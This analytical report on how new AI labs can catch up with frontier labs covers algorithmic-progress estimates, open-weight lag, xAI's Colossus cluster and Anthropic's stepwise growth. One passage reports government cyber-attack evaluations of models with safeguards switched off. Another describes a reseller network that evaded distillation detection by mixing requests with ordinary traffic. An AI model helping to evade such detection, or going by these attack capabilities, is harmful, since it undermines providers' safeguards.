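The costs in the table leave out improvements in chips, and the lags assume that the follower can use every saving at its own scale. Even so, the lags vary much less than the costs. Increasing the saving from 3-fold to 60-fold makes the old capability twenty times cheaper but only halves the lag, because the target keeps rising as the leader adds compute.

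### Why the estimates differ

The 3-fold figure comes from a 2024 study led by Anson Ho, which covered models from 2012 to 2023 and looked only at pre-training. Later work includes some of the gains from reinforcement learning and other post-training, so its estimates should be higher.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, scored models by the method behind the ECI, though on a different scale, and then fitted

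C = k × ln(F) + b

where C is a model's capability, F is its training compute, k is the capability gained by adding compute, and b is the quality of its methods and data. They estimated k at 0.168 and found that b rose by 0.297 a year at the frontier. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

The result depends heavily on k, which Ho and colleagues estimated from only twelve models in three generations of Meta's Llama. Llama 2 alone implies a 4-fold annual fall, and Llama 3.1 implies about 20-fold. Accounting for the uncertainty within each generation, they give a range of 1 to 50.

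A simpler approach is to choose a test score, find the model that reached it with the least compute at each date, and draw a line through those models. Aaron Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit, did this at many score levels with data from 2023 to 2025. The median fall in required compute was 16-fold a year. An average weighted towards the score levels Scher considered more informative was 57-fold, which he rounded to 60.

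The yearly fall varied between individual lines, from about 2-fold at one score level to almost 30,000-fold at another. The steeper line began with Grok 3, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level about a week later with an estimated tenth or so of the compute. xAI had used a lot of compute for that level of performance, so the gap doesn't reflect tenfold progress in a week. A critic argued that such cases drove the whole result, but when Scher removed Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1 model, the median stayed at 16 and the weighted average fell only to 44.

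A comparison of two models from the Chinese company Alibaba is easier to interpret. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and outperformed it with roughly a tenth of the training compute. At that pace, the compute needed to reach a given level of performance would fall about 40-fold a year. But the newer model wrote much longer answers and cost more to run, which offset some of the savings in training. A lab with many customers would keep paying that extra cost for as long as it served the model.

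The estimates also treat distillation differently. Ho and colleagues excluded models they knew to be distilled, to relate a model's capability to its own training compute. Scher kept them because followers do learn from existing models. Scher's choice is better for a new lab's budget if the lab can legally train on a strong model's outputs. Otherwise, the lab should plan with a lower figure.

Epoch AI thinks better data also accounts for much of the fall, perhaps most of it. Data costs money, and Surge AI, which supplies it, had revenue of over $1 billion by August 2025. A lab that cuts its training compute tenfold may therefore have to spend some of the savings on data, so its total cost falls by less than the estimates suggest.

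A range of about 3- to 20-fold seems reasonable for planning. Scher's overall estimate was 20-fold, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200, and Epoch AI's article gives its author's guess of 10-fold, with an interval of 2 to 50. A lab that plans on 60-fold and gets 6-fold will need ten times the compute it budgeted.

### How far behind the followers are

The lag is the time between the best closed model first reaching a score and an open-weight model matching it. Epoch AI estimated a lag of about four months for open-weight models in May 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, put the lag on cyber tasks at four to seven months in July 2026.

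At 14 ECI points a year, a four-month lag is just under 5 points. On the FrontierMath curve used above, that is the difference between scoring 50% and 82%. The lag formula implies that a follower four months behind uses between about a sixth and two fifths of the leader's compute, depending on r. Open-weight developers may be less short of chips than their public image suggests, or distillation may be helping them a good deal.

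The lag of open-weight models mostly reflects the position of Chinese labs, which now publish most of the strongest ones, and not every new lab is as far behind. On Ho and colleagues' scale, xAI's closed Grok 4 scored 2.51 in July 2025, and OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 2.65 a month later. With the frontier rising 0.55 a year, that difference equals about three months of progress. xAI got that close with one of the largest training runs known at the time, so its success is weak evidence of what a lab with a small cluster can do.

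Average scores can also hide large differences on the hardest tasks. Woodward and Rogoyski summarise a joint British and American government assessment of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, an open-weight model from July 2026. The testers gave it 41 recent security flaws in V8, which runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser.

| | Kimi K3 | Leading closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Gained full control of the targeted program | 0 of 41 tasks | 20 of 41 on average |
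| Average progress through a 32-step simulated network attack | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |
| Completed the whole attack | 1 time in 10 | 6 or 7 times in 10 |

The testers had switched off some of the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers wouldn't see the full gap. Still, a model that finishes a long job in one of ten attempts is much less useful than one that finishes it in six, even if their developers reached similar average scores within a few months of each other.

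Reliability matters more as jobs get longer. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes a 20-step job in about 12% of attempts, compared with about 1% for a model that gets each step right 80% of the time. The first model is about ten times as likely to finish the job, but a buyer who sees only their scores of 90 and 80 on a test of single steps might think they are similar.

A follower can look closer to the leaders than it is, because developers of later models have had more time to tune them to public tests. The choice of tests also affects the size of the gap. When Artificial Analysis moved to version 5 of its index, the measured gap for open-weight models quadrupled.

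Lags measured from public release dates also leave out the time when leaders have models they haven't released. If a leader uses a model internally for three months before releasing it, and a follower publishes an equally good model four months after that release, the follower is seven months behind. Outsiders usually can't correct for this because they don't know when the leader finished training.

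### Will the gap close?

Grogan (2026), in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, claims that open-weight models have already reached frontier performance and that pre-training no longer protects the leaders. His main example compares DeepSeek's cost of under $6 million with Amodei's forecast of $5–10 billion for frontier training in 2025 and 2026. DeepSeek's figure is the rental price of a single run, while Amodei's is a forecast for a later and larger generation of models, so the comparison can't show that DeepSeek did the same job for a thousandth of the price.

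Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, make a better case from diminishing returns. They compare a leader whose spending grows about 3.6-fold a year with a "meek" developer who always spends $1,000. Both benefit from chips that improve 1.4-fold a year and methods that improve 2.8-fold. Under a scaling law like Chinchilla's, each developer's loss above the floor shrinks as compute grows, so the gap between them is

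gap = A × (3.9^t × C₀)^(−0.155) − A × (14^t × C₀)^(−0.155)

where t is the number of years, C₀ is the compute that $1,000 bought at the start, and A is a fitted constant. The gap begins at zero, rises to about 0.20 after a little over three years and then falls to about 0.09 after ten. By then, the leader is spending roughly $340 million for every $1,000 that the meek developer spends.

The gap closes because no model's loss can fall below a certain minimum. The leader gets near that minimum early, and the meek developer slowly follows. With the less steep exponent from an earlier scaling law, the gap peaks after about ten years instead of three, so a new lab could go bankrupt long before convergence helped it.

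It is also unclear whether a small gap in loss means a small gap in usefulness. Arithmetic makes up only a small share of ordinary text, so learning it barely changes a model's average loss. In contests, such as those between cyber attackers and defenders, a slight advantage can decide most outcomes. Gundlach and colleagues raise these objections themselves, and are also unsure whether their conclusion holds for reinforcement learning, which teaches models to do things that aren't in human text.

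Their data on real models are mixed. The gap in test scores between the best models and the best cheap ones shrank quickly, but when they compared models by number of parameters instead, the gap seemed to stay constant or grow.

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026), a follow-up to *Meek Models*, shows that whether followers catch up depends partly on the measure. A test score can't exceed 100%, so any two models that keep improving will eventually have similar scores. But a model that scores 99% still makes ten times as many mistakes as one that scores 99.9%. That difference may not matter to a customer with simple tasks, who can use the cheaper model, but it matters to one who needs a million correct operations in a row.

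### Will the gap widen?

Mertens and colleagues tested how much of the leaders' advantage comes from compute and how much from private methods, which they call "secret sauce". For 809 models from October 2022 to March 2025, they related each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, to its training compute, release period and developer. They expressed scores as log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the share of correct answers after a correction for guessing. Ten times the compute added 0.79, enough to raise p from 50% to 69%.

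Mertens and colleagues then used the same formula to explain how the best score rose from Llama 2's 30% to GPT-4.5's 85%. Extra compute added 2.9 to the log-odds, methods shared across the industry added 0.7, and OpenAI's advantage over Meta as a developer added 0.3. Factors specific to the two models subtracted 1.3. Overall, they attribute 80–90% of frontier performance to compute.

One of their inputs, an outside estimate that GPT-4.5 used about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, looks wrong. At $2 per chip-hour and 35% utilisation, that much compute would cost more than $6 billion, but Denain and Wu put the final training runs of all OpenAI's 2024 models, including GPT-4.5, at about $500 million. If the true figure were a tenth as large, compute would have added about 2.1 instead of 2.9. It would still be the largest factor by far, and the awkward −1.3 would shrink to about −0.5. Compute also remained the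 main factor at the frontier when Mertens and colleagues left out all estimates from that source.

A more serious limit is that the study excludes reasoning models. Grogan notes that GPT-5 used less pre-training compute than GPT-4.5. It still scored higher on Ho and colleagues' scale, by about as much as the frontier normally advances in a year. Reinforcement learning and longer answers can evidently provide some of the gains that used to come from larger pre-training runs. Both also take compute, so they change how a lab uses its chips more than whether it needs them.

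Methods matter much more below the frontier. Among the major developers, the compute needed for a modest MMLU-Pro score of 15% fell 50-fold in about two years. Some developers used their compute up to 61 times as efficiently as a typical small developer. Microsoft had one of the largest advantages, but its small Phi models were trained partly on text generated by larger models. Some of the advantage that appears to come from private methods may therefore come from distillation.

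The leaders may also be the only ones who can find the next big improvement. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* describes a review in which University of Chicago researchers found that the largest past advances needed a lot of compute to develop and test. This fits the evidence in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that the transformer's advantage grew with scale. Once a leader has shown that such an advance works, a follower can still copy it if the leader publishes it or the idea leaks.

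Leaders can make copying harder. Anthropic says it has built systems to detect distillation, shares information about suspicious accounts with other companies, and is developing ways to make Claude's outputs less useful for training competitors without making them worse for customers. These measures have to work against determined buyers. One reseller network controlled more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with ordinary traffic.

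Withdrawing a model altogether is much more effective, because competitors can't query a model that nobody outside the company can use. In June 2026, the American government required Anthropic to get a licence before giving foreigners access to its two most advanced models, and the company disabled them for everyone because it couldn't quickly tell which users were foreign. But a company that withdraws a model loses the sales, so a leader with large chip bills can't keep its best models private for long unless investors cover the lost revenue.

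### When AI does the research

AI systems that help with AI research could give their owners a lead that followers can't easily close by spending more. Suppose two labs each cut the compute needed for a given capability 6-fold a year, and one of them then uses AI to do two years of research in one. Its compute needs fall 36-fold that year, so it ends the year needing a sixth of its competitor's compute for the same result.

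This advantage mostly disappears if both labs can rent the same AI. It persists if the leader keeps its best model for its own researchers, or if only the leader has enough chips to run thousands of copies and test their ideas. Most new labs already lack that many chips.

The process could also reinforce itself, because better methods make AI researchers cheaper and more capable. Economists describe this with r, the returns to research (a different r from the one in the lag formula). Each doubling of cumulative research effort multiplies efficiency by 2^r. If r is above 1, each round of improvements makes the next one faster, but if it is below 1, the process slows down unless people or chips are added. Existing estimates of r fall on both sides of 1.

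Epoch AI's article argues that runaway progress is less likely than not, because many improvements only help in large training runs and AI researchers would have to wait for chips to carry them out. It gives a 15% chance that, once AI can automate AI research, software progress will reach something like 100,000-fold in a year. A new lab can't plan around such an outcome, but more modest acceleration would hurt it too. If progress became three times as fast, a follower that was still four months behind would trail by 14 ECI points instead of about 5, and could have a much worse product.

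### Staying close and overtaking

Most of the savings in this section exist only while another lab is ahead. A student model learns little from a teacher model it has already matched, and the leading lab can't look at a competitor's product to find out what is possible. In the lag formula, the lag reaches zero only when f is 1, meaning the follower has as much compute as the leader. To get ahead, the follower needs more compute than the leader or better methods of its own.

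There is good evidence that new labs can stay close to the leaders, but much less that they can overtake them. Open-weight developers have kept within several months of the leaders on average scores, and even by the lowest estimate of how fast costs are falling, a lab can match last year's capability with a third of the money. Newcomers have beaten the leaders on individual tests, as Moonshot AI did on Terminal-Bench 4.0, but none was first on the overall rankings in late 2026.

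A lab could still overtake the leaders by discovering a method that makes its compute ten times more effective and keeping that method private. Mertens and colleagues found large differences in efficiency among small models, which suggests this is possible. The lab would then have to show that the method works at frontier scale, which would require a frontier-sized cluster.

Staying close behind the leaders may be enough for a lab that sells cheap models, since many customers don't need the newest capability. It puts a lab that wants to charge frontier prices in a difficult position. If other companies' models also earn most of their money in their first six months, as Anthropic's seem to, a lab that releases a comparable model four months later has only about two months to sell it at those prices.

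## Buying a very large cluster first

A lab that wants to overtake the leaders eventually needs a frontier-sized cluster, and a scale-first lab gets one at the start. The clearest example is xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023. Its spending and losses are public because it now belongs to SpaceX, Musk's rocket and satellite company, which listed on the stock market in June 2026.

### The case for buying first

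A lab can plan a chip purchase more reliably than a scientific discovery, and it can use scaling laws to estimate roughly how much a larger training run will improve its model. Mertens and colleagues attributed 80–90% of frontier performance to compute, so a lab with plenty of chips may be able to compete even if its methods are ordinary.

According to SpaceX's *S-1/A#1*, an amended prospectus for its listing, the main limits on AI growth are physical: chip manufacturing, data centres and power. SpaceX also expects a feedback loop in which cheaper computing allows more training, which improves the model and attracts more users.

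Waiting is also risky, because competitors may take the available chips and power. In mid-2024, xAI was renting about 16,000 chips from Oracle and was close to signing a $10 billion deal for a much larger cluster. xAI broke off the talks because Musk thought Oracle would take too long to build the cluster, according to InfoCity's *Сорвалась сделка между Oracle и xAI* (2024), which relays a Wall Street Journal report. Oracle said the region xAI had chosen didn't have enough power.

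A large cluster may also attract staff. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in July 2025 that the researchers he was recruiting wanted as many chips and as few people reporting to them as possible. A researcher who has to wait weeks to test an idea has good reason to move to a lab with spare capacity.

### What the strategy risks

Chips lose value whether or not anyone uses them. At the rate Cottier and colleagues assumed, a $4 billion cluster of 100,000 chips is worth about $2.9 billion after one year and $2.1 billion after two. If the lab takes two years to develop a product that people will pay for, the cluster will have lost almost half its value before the first sale.

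Idle chips also raise the cost of each useful hour of computing. A chip that loses $1.50 of value an hour costs $1.50 per useful hour if it is always busy and $3 if it is busy half the time. If a lab can rent chips for $2 an hour, owning them is cheaper only if it keeps them busy more than about three quarters of the time, and electricity costs raise that threshold.

A lab must make its debt payments regardless of how its model turns out. At the end of 2025, xAI had about $3 billion of notes outstanding at 12.5% interest, which cost it roughly $375 million a year. According to *xAI burned $6.4B last year* (2026), combined revenue from subscriptions to Grok, xAI's chatbot, and X, its social network, grew by $365 million in 2025, slightly less than a year's interest on those notes.

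SpaceX reported that the combined company owed about $22 billion at the end of 2025. Of that, $13.5 billion was due in 2029, when a chip from 2024 will be five years old, and $6 billion was due in 2030.

### How xAI built Colossus

xAI released its first model, Grok-1, in November 2023. It then built its own cluster, Colossus, inside a former factory in Memphis, Tennessee. Musk announced at the start of September 2024 that the first 100,000 Nvidia chips were online, 122 days after work began. Counting back puts the start in early May, about two months before xAI ended its talks with Oracle.

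xAI saved a lot of time by reusing the shell of an existing building. Instead of waiting for the grid to supply all the power, it installed dozens of gas turbines, which led to protests over air pollution in a mostly Black neighbourhood, as The Standard's *Musk defends AI ambitions as IPO reveals trouble* reports. The cluster had grown to about 200,000 chips by March 2025 and later passed 220,000, according to The Tech Portal's *Elon Musk clarifies SpaceX's Colossus AI lease with Anthropic* (2026).

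Epoch AI estimates that Grok 3, which xAI released in February 2025, took about 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train. At 35% utilisation, 100,000 H100s would take about 154 days to do this, which fits the five and a half months between Musk's announcement and the release. The same run would have taken more than two and a half years on 16,000 H100s.

xAI then built a second site nearby, Colossus 2. By September 2026, Epoch AI ranked it as the largest operational AI data centre in the world, at about 946 megawatts. SpaceX's total computing capacity reached 1.7 gigawatts at the end of that month, according to Fakti.bg's *SpaceX beats expectations with $14.6 billion in revenue*.

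### What it cost

The table gives results for SpaceX's AI segment from the company's prospectus. The results include X for every year, although xAI bought X only in March 2025. SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | First quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $3.0 billion | $2.6 billion | $3.2 billion | $0.8 billion |
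| Operating loss | $4.0 billion | $1.6 billion | $6.4 billion | $2.5 billion |
| Capital spending | $0.5 billion | $5.6 billion | $12.7 billion | $7.7 billion |
| Computing capacity at the end of the period | 0 | 0.3 gigawatts | 0.8 gigawatts | 1 gigawatt |

The 2023 loss has little to do with building AI, because $3.8 billion of it was a write-down of intangible assets. Much of the revenue also has little to do with AI, since advertising brought in $1.8 billion of the $3.2 billion in 2025. Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* (2026) points out that X and xAI together earned about a third less in the first quarter of 2026 than Twitter alone had in the quarter before Musk bought it.

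From the start of 2024 to March 2026, the segment needed an estimated total of about $27.6 billion in cash before interest, roughly twice what the nine start-ups in the earlier funding table raised in their listed rounds. This estimate adds capital spending to losses, leaving out depreciation, pay in shares and restructuring charges. Including depreciation would count some of the chips twice, once in capital spending and again in the losses.

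An independent lab would have found it very hard to raise that much with so little AI revenue. xAI could keep spending because it joined SpaceX, which had a profitable satellite-internet business, Starlink, and excellent access to investors. Even so, SpaceX's cash fell from $24.75 billion to $15.85 billion in the first quarter of 2026, while its debt reached $29.1 billion, according to Morningstar's *SpaceX's IPO filing*.

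The June listing relieved the pressure. SpaceX raised $85.7 billion after costs and another $25 billion from bonds, according to Statementdog's *Space Exploration Technologies Corp (SPCX) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026). Investors were less happy about how quickly it was spending the money. SiliconANGLE's *SpaceX stock falls 8% as first earnings beat is overshadowed* (2026) puts company-wide capital spending at $18 billion in the second quarter, billions more than analysts expected.

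### Where Grok ended up

xAI briefly reached the frontier about two years after its founding. When Grok 4 came out in July 2025, Artificial Analysis ranked it first, with a score of 73 on its index at the time, against 70 for OpenAI's o3. GPT-5 overtook Grok 4 a month later.

xAI had one of the largest collections of AI chips in the world, but in September 2026 its Grok 4.7 scored 46 on a newer version of the index, while Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58. Xiaomi, a Chinese company best known for its phones, reported a score of 46.3 for MiMo-V2.6-Pro, an open-weight model that anyone could download for free.

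SpaceX's prospectus gives a more flattering measure. It says that within two years of its first release, Grok reached frontier-level performance on GPQA Diamond, the science test that Artificial Analysis later dropped, and that this was faster than other leading developers had reported. But xAI started later and could use methods those developers had already worked out.

Grok 4.7 is only a partial test of what Colossus 2 can do. SpaceX was training Grok 5 there in May 2026, but the models it released from July to September were all versions of Grok 4. If Grok 5 turns out to be much better, the September score will have been a temporary low for xAI. Still, xAI's computing capacity grew more than fivefold between the end of 2024 and September 2026, and it fell in the rankings over the second half of that period.

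Part of the explanation is that xAI used less than half of Colossus's capacity in 2025, according to a New York Times report on internal documents, cited in TechRadar's *Sell compute because we can’t compete*. By the arithmetic above, each useful chip-hour at that level of use costs more than $3, so xAI would probably have paid less for that year's work by renting.

### Renting the cluster to Anthropic

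In May 2026, SpaceX agreed to rent computing capacity at both Memphis sites to Anthropic, one of the rivals it had built them to compete with. The original price was $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, with a lower fee while the capacity came online, and either side could end the agreement on 90 days' notice. Anthropic got all of Colossus 1, with more than 220,000 chips and 300 megawatts of capacity.

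According to CNA's *Musk says SpaceX did not commit to long-term Colossus lease with Anthropic*, Musk later that month described this as a 180-day lease with 90 days' notice afterwards, correcting the many people who had read it as a three-year deal worth about $45 billion. He said SpaceX had asked for the short term because it might need the chips back.

The two companies kept expanding the agreement until October. Anthropic can now spend up to $120.5 billion into 2029. Spending would reach about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expects in December 2026. IBTimes UK's *Misanthropic and Evil* stresses that the total is a ceiling. Neither side can cancel the contracts until their lock-in periods end in January and March 2027, after which each contract needs only 90 days' notice.

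If either company gave notice as soon as it could, the contracts would end between about April and June 2027. SpaceX would then collect roughly $16–22 billion from December 2026 onwards, less than a fifth of the headline figure.

SpaceX attributed 34.5% of its third-quarter revenue to one customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic. That is about $5.0 billion, almost exactly what Anthropic reported paying for short-term compute in the same quarter. The match could be a coincidence, but it suggests that most of the expensive compute behind Anthropic's operating loss came from SpaceX.

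### Whether the bet failed

Musk has sounded as if xAI's attempt to build the best model had failed. The New York Times reported that in August 2026 he renamed an internal group chat "Sell compute because we can't compete". In November, the head of SpaceX's AI division told staff that the company was falling behind Anthropic, according to IBTimes UK's *Can't Beat Them, Rent to Them*. SpaceX also disbanded the 60-person team behind Grok's image and video generator that month. But Musk says publicly that he will never give up, and it would be unusual for a company to abandon its main model while training the next one.

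Colossus looks much better as an investment in data centres. The AI segment's revenue rose from $2.56 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to $7.56 billion in the third, and SpaceX as a whole made an operating profit of $2.79 billion (Gerut, 2026, *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*). Most of the segment's revenue came from renting out capacity (Sriram, 2026, *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges*). Its customers include Anthropic, Google and Reflection AI, one of the start-ups in the earlier table.

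Even if all $18 billion of SpaceX's second-quarter capital spending had gone to AI, the segment would have spent about $61 billion between the start of 2023 and September 2026. At full delivery, Anthropic would pay about $3.1 billion a month and Google $920 million, the fee in SpaceX's filing. By a rough calculation, SpaceX would need about 15 months of those payments to recover the $61 billion, not counting the cost of electricity and staff, but Anthropic can end its rental well before then.

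SpaceX also keeps buying more chips. It spent $16.4 billion on AI equipment and buildings in the third quarter, while the two contracts would bring in about $12 billion a quarter. Each purchase therefore extends the time for which it needs paying tenants.

The rental income protects SpaceX if Grok loses to another lab's model, because the winner will probably want more chips. Musk, whose company would be the seller, has said that Anthropic might want another 10 gigawatts, but no contract is confirmed. The income gives much less protection if demand for AI falls everywhere, since SpaceX's tenants would then have spare chips. In EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026), the analyst Craig Moffett argues that the buildout needs customers outside the technology industry.

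Timing also helped SpaceX, which had capacity available just as Anthropic's demand was outgrowing its supply and chip rental prices were rising. A lab that gives up on its own model when rental prices are falling, as they seemed to be in December 2026, could get far less for the same cluster.

### Inflection AI

Inflection AI, an American start-up, tried a smaller version of this strategy. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI lab DeepMind, started the company in 2022 with Karén Simonyan and Reid Hoffman. In June 2023, it raised $1.3 billion from investors including Microsoft and Nvidia and announced a cluster of 22,000 H100 chips, which would have been one of the largest in the world. At $40,000 a chip, the cluster would cost about $880 million, or about two thirds of the money raised.

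In March 2024, Inflection released Inflection-2.5, which came close to GPT-4 in the company's own tests. Its chatbot, Pi, had about a million daily users but earned very little. Less than two weeks after the release, Suleyman and Simonyan left for Microsoft, and most of the roughly 70 staff went with them. Microsoft reportedly paid about $650 million, mostly to license Inflection's models, and Inflection turned to selling AI services to businesses.

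Inflection failed, but its investors reportedly got their money back with a modest profit. Microsoft already had plenty of chips and mainly wanted Inflection's people. A lab's founders can leave within days, even if it has a cluster under contract for years.

### Meta's second attempt

Money and chips are hardly a constraint for Meta. Its Llama 4 models disappointed many developers in April 2025, and it postponed the largest of them. That June, it agreed to pay $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, which supplies training data, and hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang. Wang became head of a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, which recruited researchers with the enormous pay packages described earlier.

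In April 2026, about nine months after it was formed, the division released Muse Spark, the first in a new family of models that replaced Llama. Meta planned capital spending of $125–145 billion for 2026, more than twice the most that SpaceX's AI segment could have spent in almost four years. Yet Meta's best model was still nine points behind Google's in early November.

Meta could write off a disappointing generation of models, hire a new team and start again because its advertising business covered the cost. A start-up that has spent two thirds of its money on chips can't do that. Like SpaceX, Meta may end up renting out chips. Zuckerberg told shareholders in May that the company could sell cloud computing if it built more capacity than it needed.

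### What compute did not buy

Compute got xAI to the frontier quickly, but it didn't stop researchers and engineers from leaving. Two engineers who had played a large part in building Colossus left for OpenAI in July 2025, according to Teslarati's *These Tesla, X, and xAI engineers were just poached by OpenAI*. More than 50 researchers and engineers left in the months after SpaceX bought xAI, and Musk said in March 2026 that he was rebuilding the company from the foundations up. These departures suggest that chips are not the main thing researchers want, since xAI had many sitting idle.

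The cluster didn't attract many paying customers either. About 117 million people a month were using Grok's AI features in early 2026, largely because Grok is built into X, but few of them paid much. SpaceX (2026) announced in its second-quarter results that it would buy Cursor, which makes a popular programming tool, for $60 billion. Cursor has business customers, and SpaceX expects to use Cursor's records of how programmers work to improve Grok. The $60 billion price is more than twice what SpaceX's AI segment spent on equipment and buildings from 2023 to March 2026.

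Anthropic, by contrast, has consistently had more customer demand than available compute, according to its prospectus as quoted by Tom's Hardware. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* credits Anthropic's lead largely to an early focus on business customers. Anthropic could rent more chips within months, though at a high price, while SpaceX has had much more trouble buying the staff and customers it lacked.

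These cases suggest that a lab should have researchers ready to use a cluster before it pays for one. It should also negotiate the right to rent spare chips to others, including competitors, because a contract that forbids this would leave it paying the full bill for a cluster it can't fill. But there are too few cases to prove that buying first is always a mistake, and Musk's management may explain as much of xAI's record as the company's strategy does.

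## Growing in steps paid for by products

A stepwise lab starts with a small model and uses each model's test scores and sales to judge its methods before deciding whether to pay for a larger one. If the results are poor, it can stop after losing a small part of what a scale-first lab would already have spent.

### What a small first step is worth

Suppose a lab has a new training method with a 20% chance of producing a frontier model. Success would earn $4 billion before development costs, and failure would earn nothing. If the lab spends $1 billion on the method straight away, its expected earnings are $800 million (0.2 × $4 billion), so it loses $200 million on average.

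Now suppose the lab spends $100 million on a small model first and spends the remaining $900 million only if that model succeeds. If this test is always accurate, the lab spends the $900 million one time in five, so its average spending falls to $280 million and its average profit is $520 million. The method is as likely to fail as before, but the lab saves $900 million in the four cases out of five when it does.

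Real tests are less reliable because some methods that look good in a small run fail in a large one. Suppose 80% of methods that work at full size pass the small test, as do 20% of methods that don't work. The lab then continues in 32% of cases, and half of those attempts succeed.

The cost of a frontier run also rises while the lab is testing. At the slower of the two growth rates estimated earlier, 2.4-fold a year, the second payment would rise from $900 million to about $1.4 billion after six months and $2.2 billion after a year.

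| Plan | Average spending | Chance of success | Average profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One $1 billion bet | $1,000 million | 20% | −$200 million |
| Small model first, test always right | $280 million | 20% | +$520 million |
| Small model first, test right 80% of the time | $388 million | 16% | +$252 million |
| The same, with a six-month delay | $546 million | 16% | +$94 million |
| The same, with a one-year delay | $791 million | 16% | −$151 million |

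At this growth rate, the staged plan loses money if the test takes longer than about nine months. If costs grow 3.5-fold a year, the limit is about six months. After a full year, the lab would do better to give up even if the small model passes, because it would pay $2.2 billion for an even chance of $4 billion.

These limits depend on the assumed prize. If the market grows while the lab is testing, the prize may grow too, and the lab loses less by waiting. Sales of the small model can also repay part of the $100 million. The lab can see from these sales whether customers want its models, which it can't learn from a scaling law.

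### How Anthropic reached the lead

Anthropic is the clearest case of a lab that reached the lead in steps. Former OpenAI researchers, including Dario and Daniela Amodei, founded it in 2021. They raised about $700 million before they had a product, and released the first version of Claude in March 2023. A year later, Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking in which people vote for the better of two anonymous answers.

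Anthropic hasn't published the sizes of its models, so the steps in its growth are easier to follow in its accounts. The revenue and losses below come from Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses*. The last column divides revenue by total operating costs.

| Period | Revenue | Operating loss | Share of costs covered by revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $41 million | $551 million | 7% |
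| 2024 | $386 million | $2.98 billion | 11% |
| 2025 | $4.59 billion | $8.06 billion | 36% |
| First half of 2026 | $16.29 billion | $0.69 billion | 96% |

Investors paid for most of Anthropic's growth until 2026. When Claude 3 Opus took first place, the company had just finished a year with only $41 million in revenue. In 2025, revenue covered only about 41% of costs, even excluding the $1.5 billion Anthropic spent settling a copyright lawsuit.

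At first, Anthropic lost money on its sales. The Decoder's *Anthropic is betting on an audacious leap* puts the company's gross margin in 2024 at minus 94%, which means it spent $1.94 on servers for every dollar it earned. But revenue grew more than ninefold in 2024 and almost twelvefold in 2025, and this evidence of demand gave investors a good reason to pay for the next step.

Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* credits an early focus on coding for much of the company's growth. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $1 billion in December 2024 to about $3 billion in May 2025, and The Decoder's *Anthropic triples revenue to $3 billion* names code generation as a key growth area. Claude Code, a tool that writes and edits programs, passed $1 billion in annualised revenue within about six months of its May 2025 release, according to vc.ru's *Anthropic заявила о прогнозируемой годовой выручке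 в $1 млрд от Claude Code*.

Coding is unusually well suited to a lab that grows in steps. A computer can check whether a program works, so similar tasks can serve both as training environments and as products. Most of Anthropic's business customers also pay by the token, so Anthropic earns more from the same customer when its models can take on longer jobs. The number of organisations spending at least $100,000 a year with Anthropic rose from under 1,000 to nearly 12,000 in a year, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs to build*.

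This income is less secure than its growth suggests. *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic's business after IPO announcement* (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026) reports that five customers provided about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and that many customers could cut their spending at any time.

A lab that grows in steps can misjudge the size of the next one even when its products sell well. In 2025, Anthropic forecast revenue of $15.2 billion for all of 2026. Its revenue was $16.96 billion in the third quarter alone, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Because it had underestimated its growth, Anthropic had to buy expensive short-term compute.

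### How much Anthropic depended on Amazon and Google

Amazon and Google staged part of their investment in Anthropic, much as in the example above. They have already put in roughly $41 billion. Amazon has promised up to $15 billion more, subject to conditions, and Google will pay another $20 billion only if Anthropic meets performance targets.

Sales through cloud marketplaces grew from 11% of Anthropic's revenue in 2023 to 48% in the first half of 2026. In that half-year, Anthropic's fees to cloud companies and other partners were $2.7 billion higher than a year earlier, an increase equal to about a sixth of its revenue for the period. A new lab that sells through a cloud company can reach large customers quickly, but it gives up part of the revenue from each sale.

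Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, notes that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion. On those figures, Anthropic reached the lead with about $10 billion of investors' money, compared with the $27.6 billion that SpaceX's AI segment needed between the start of 2024 and March 2026.

The comparison makes Anthropic look better than it should, because xAI bought its chips and Anthropic mostly rented them. Amazon, Google and other suppliers raised the capital for the data centres Anthropic used. In December 2025, Dario Amodei said he would rather have the largest revenue than the largest data centre (Fortune, 2026). A lab can make that choice only if another company is willing to build the data centres it needs.

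### Whether a later lab could repeat it

Anthropic began growing in steps when frontier models were much cheaper to train. Its 2023 revenue of $41 million was about equal to the estimated cost of GPT-4's final training run. Estimated the same way, Grok 4's run in 2025 cost around $400 million, about ten times that revenue.

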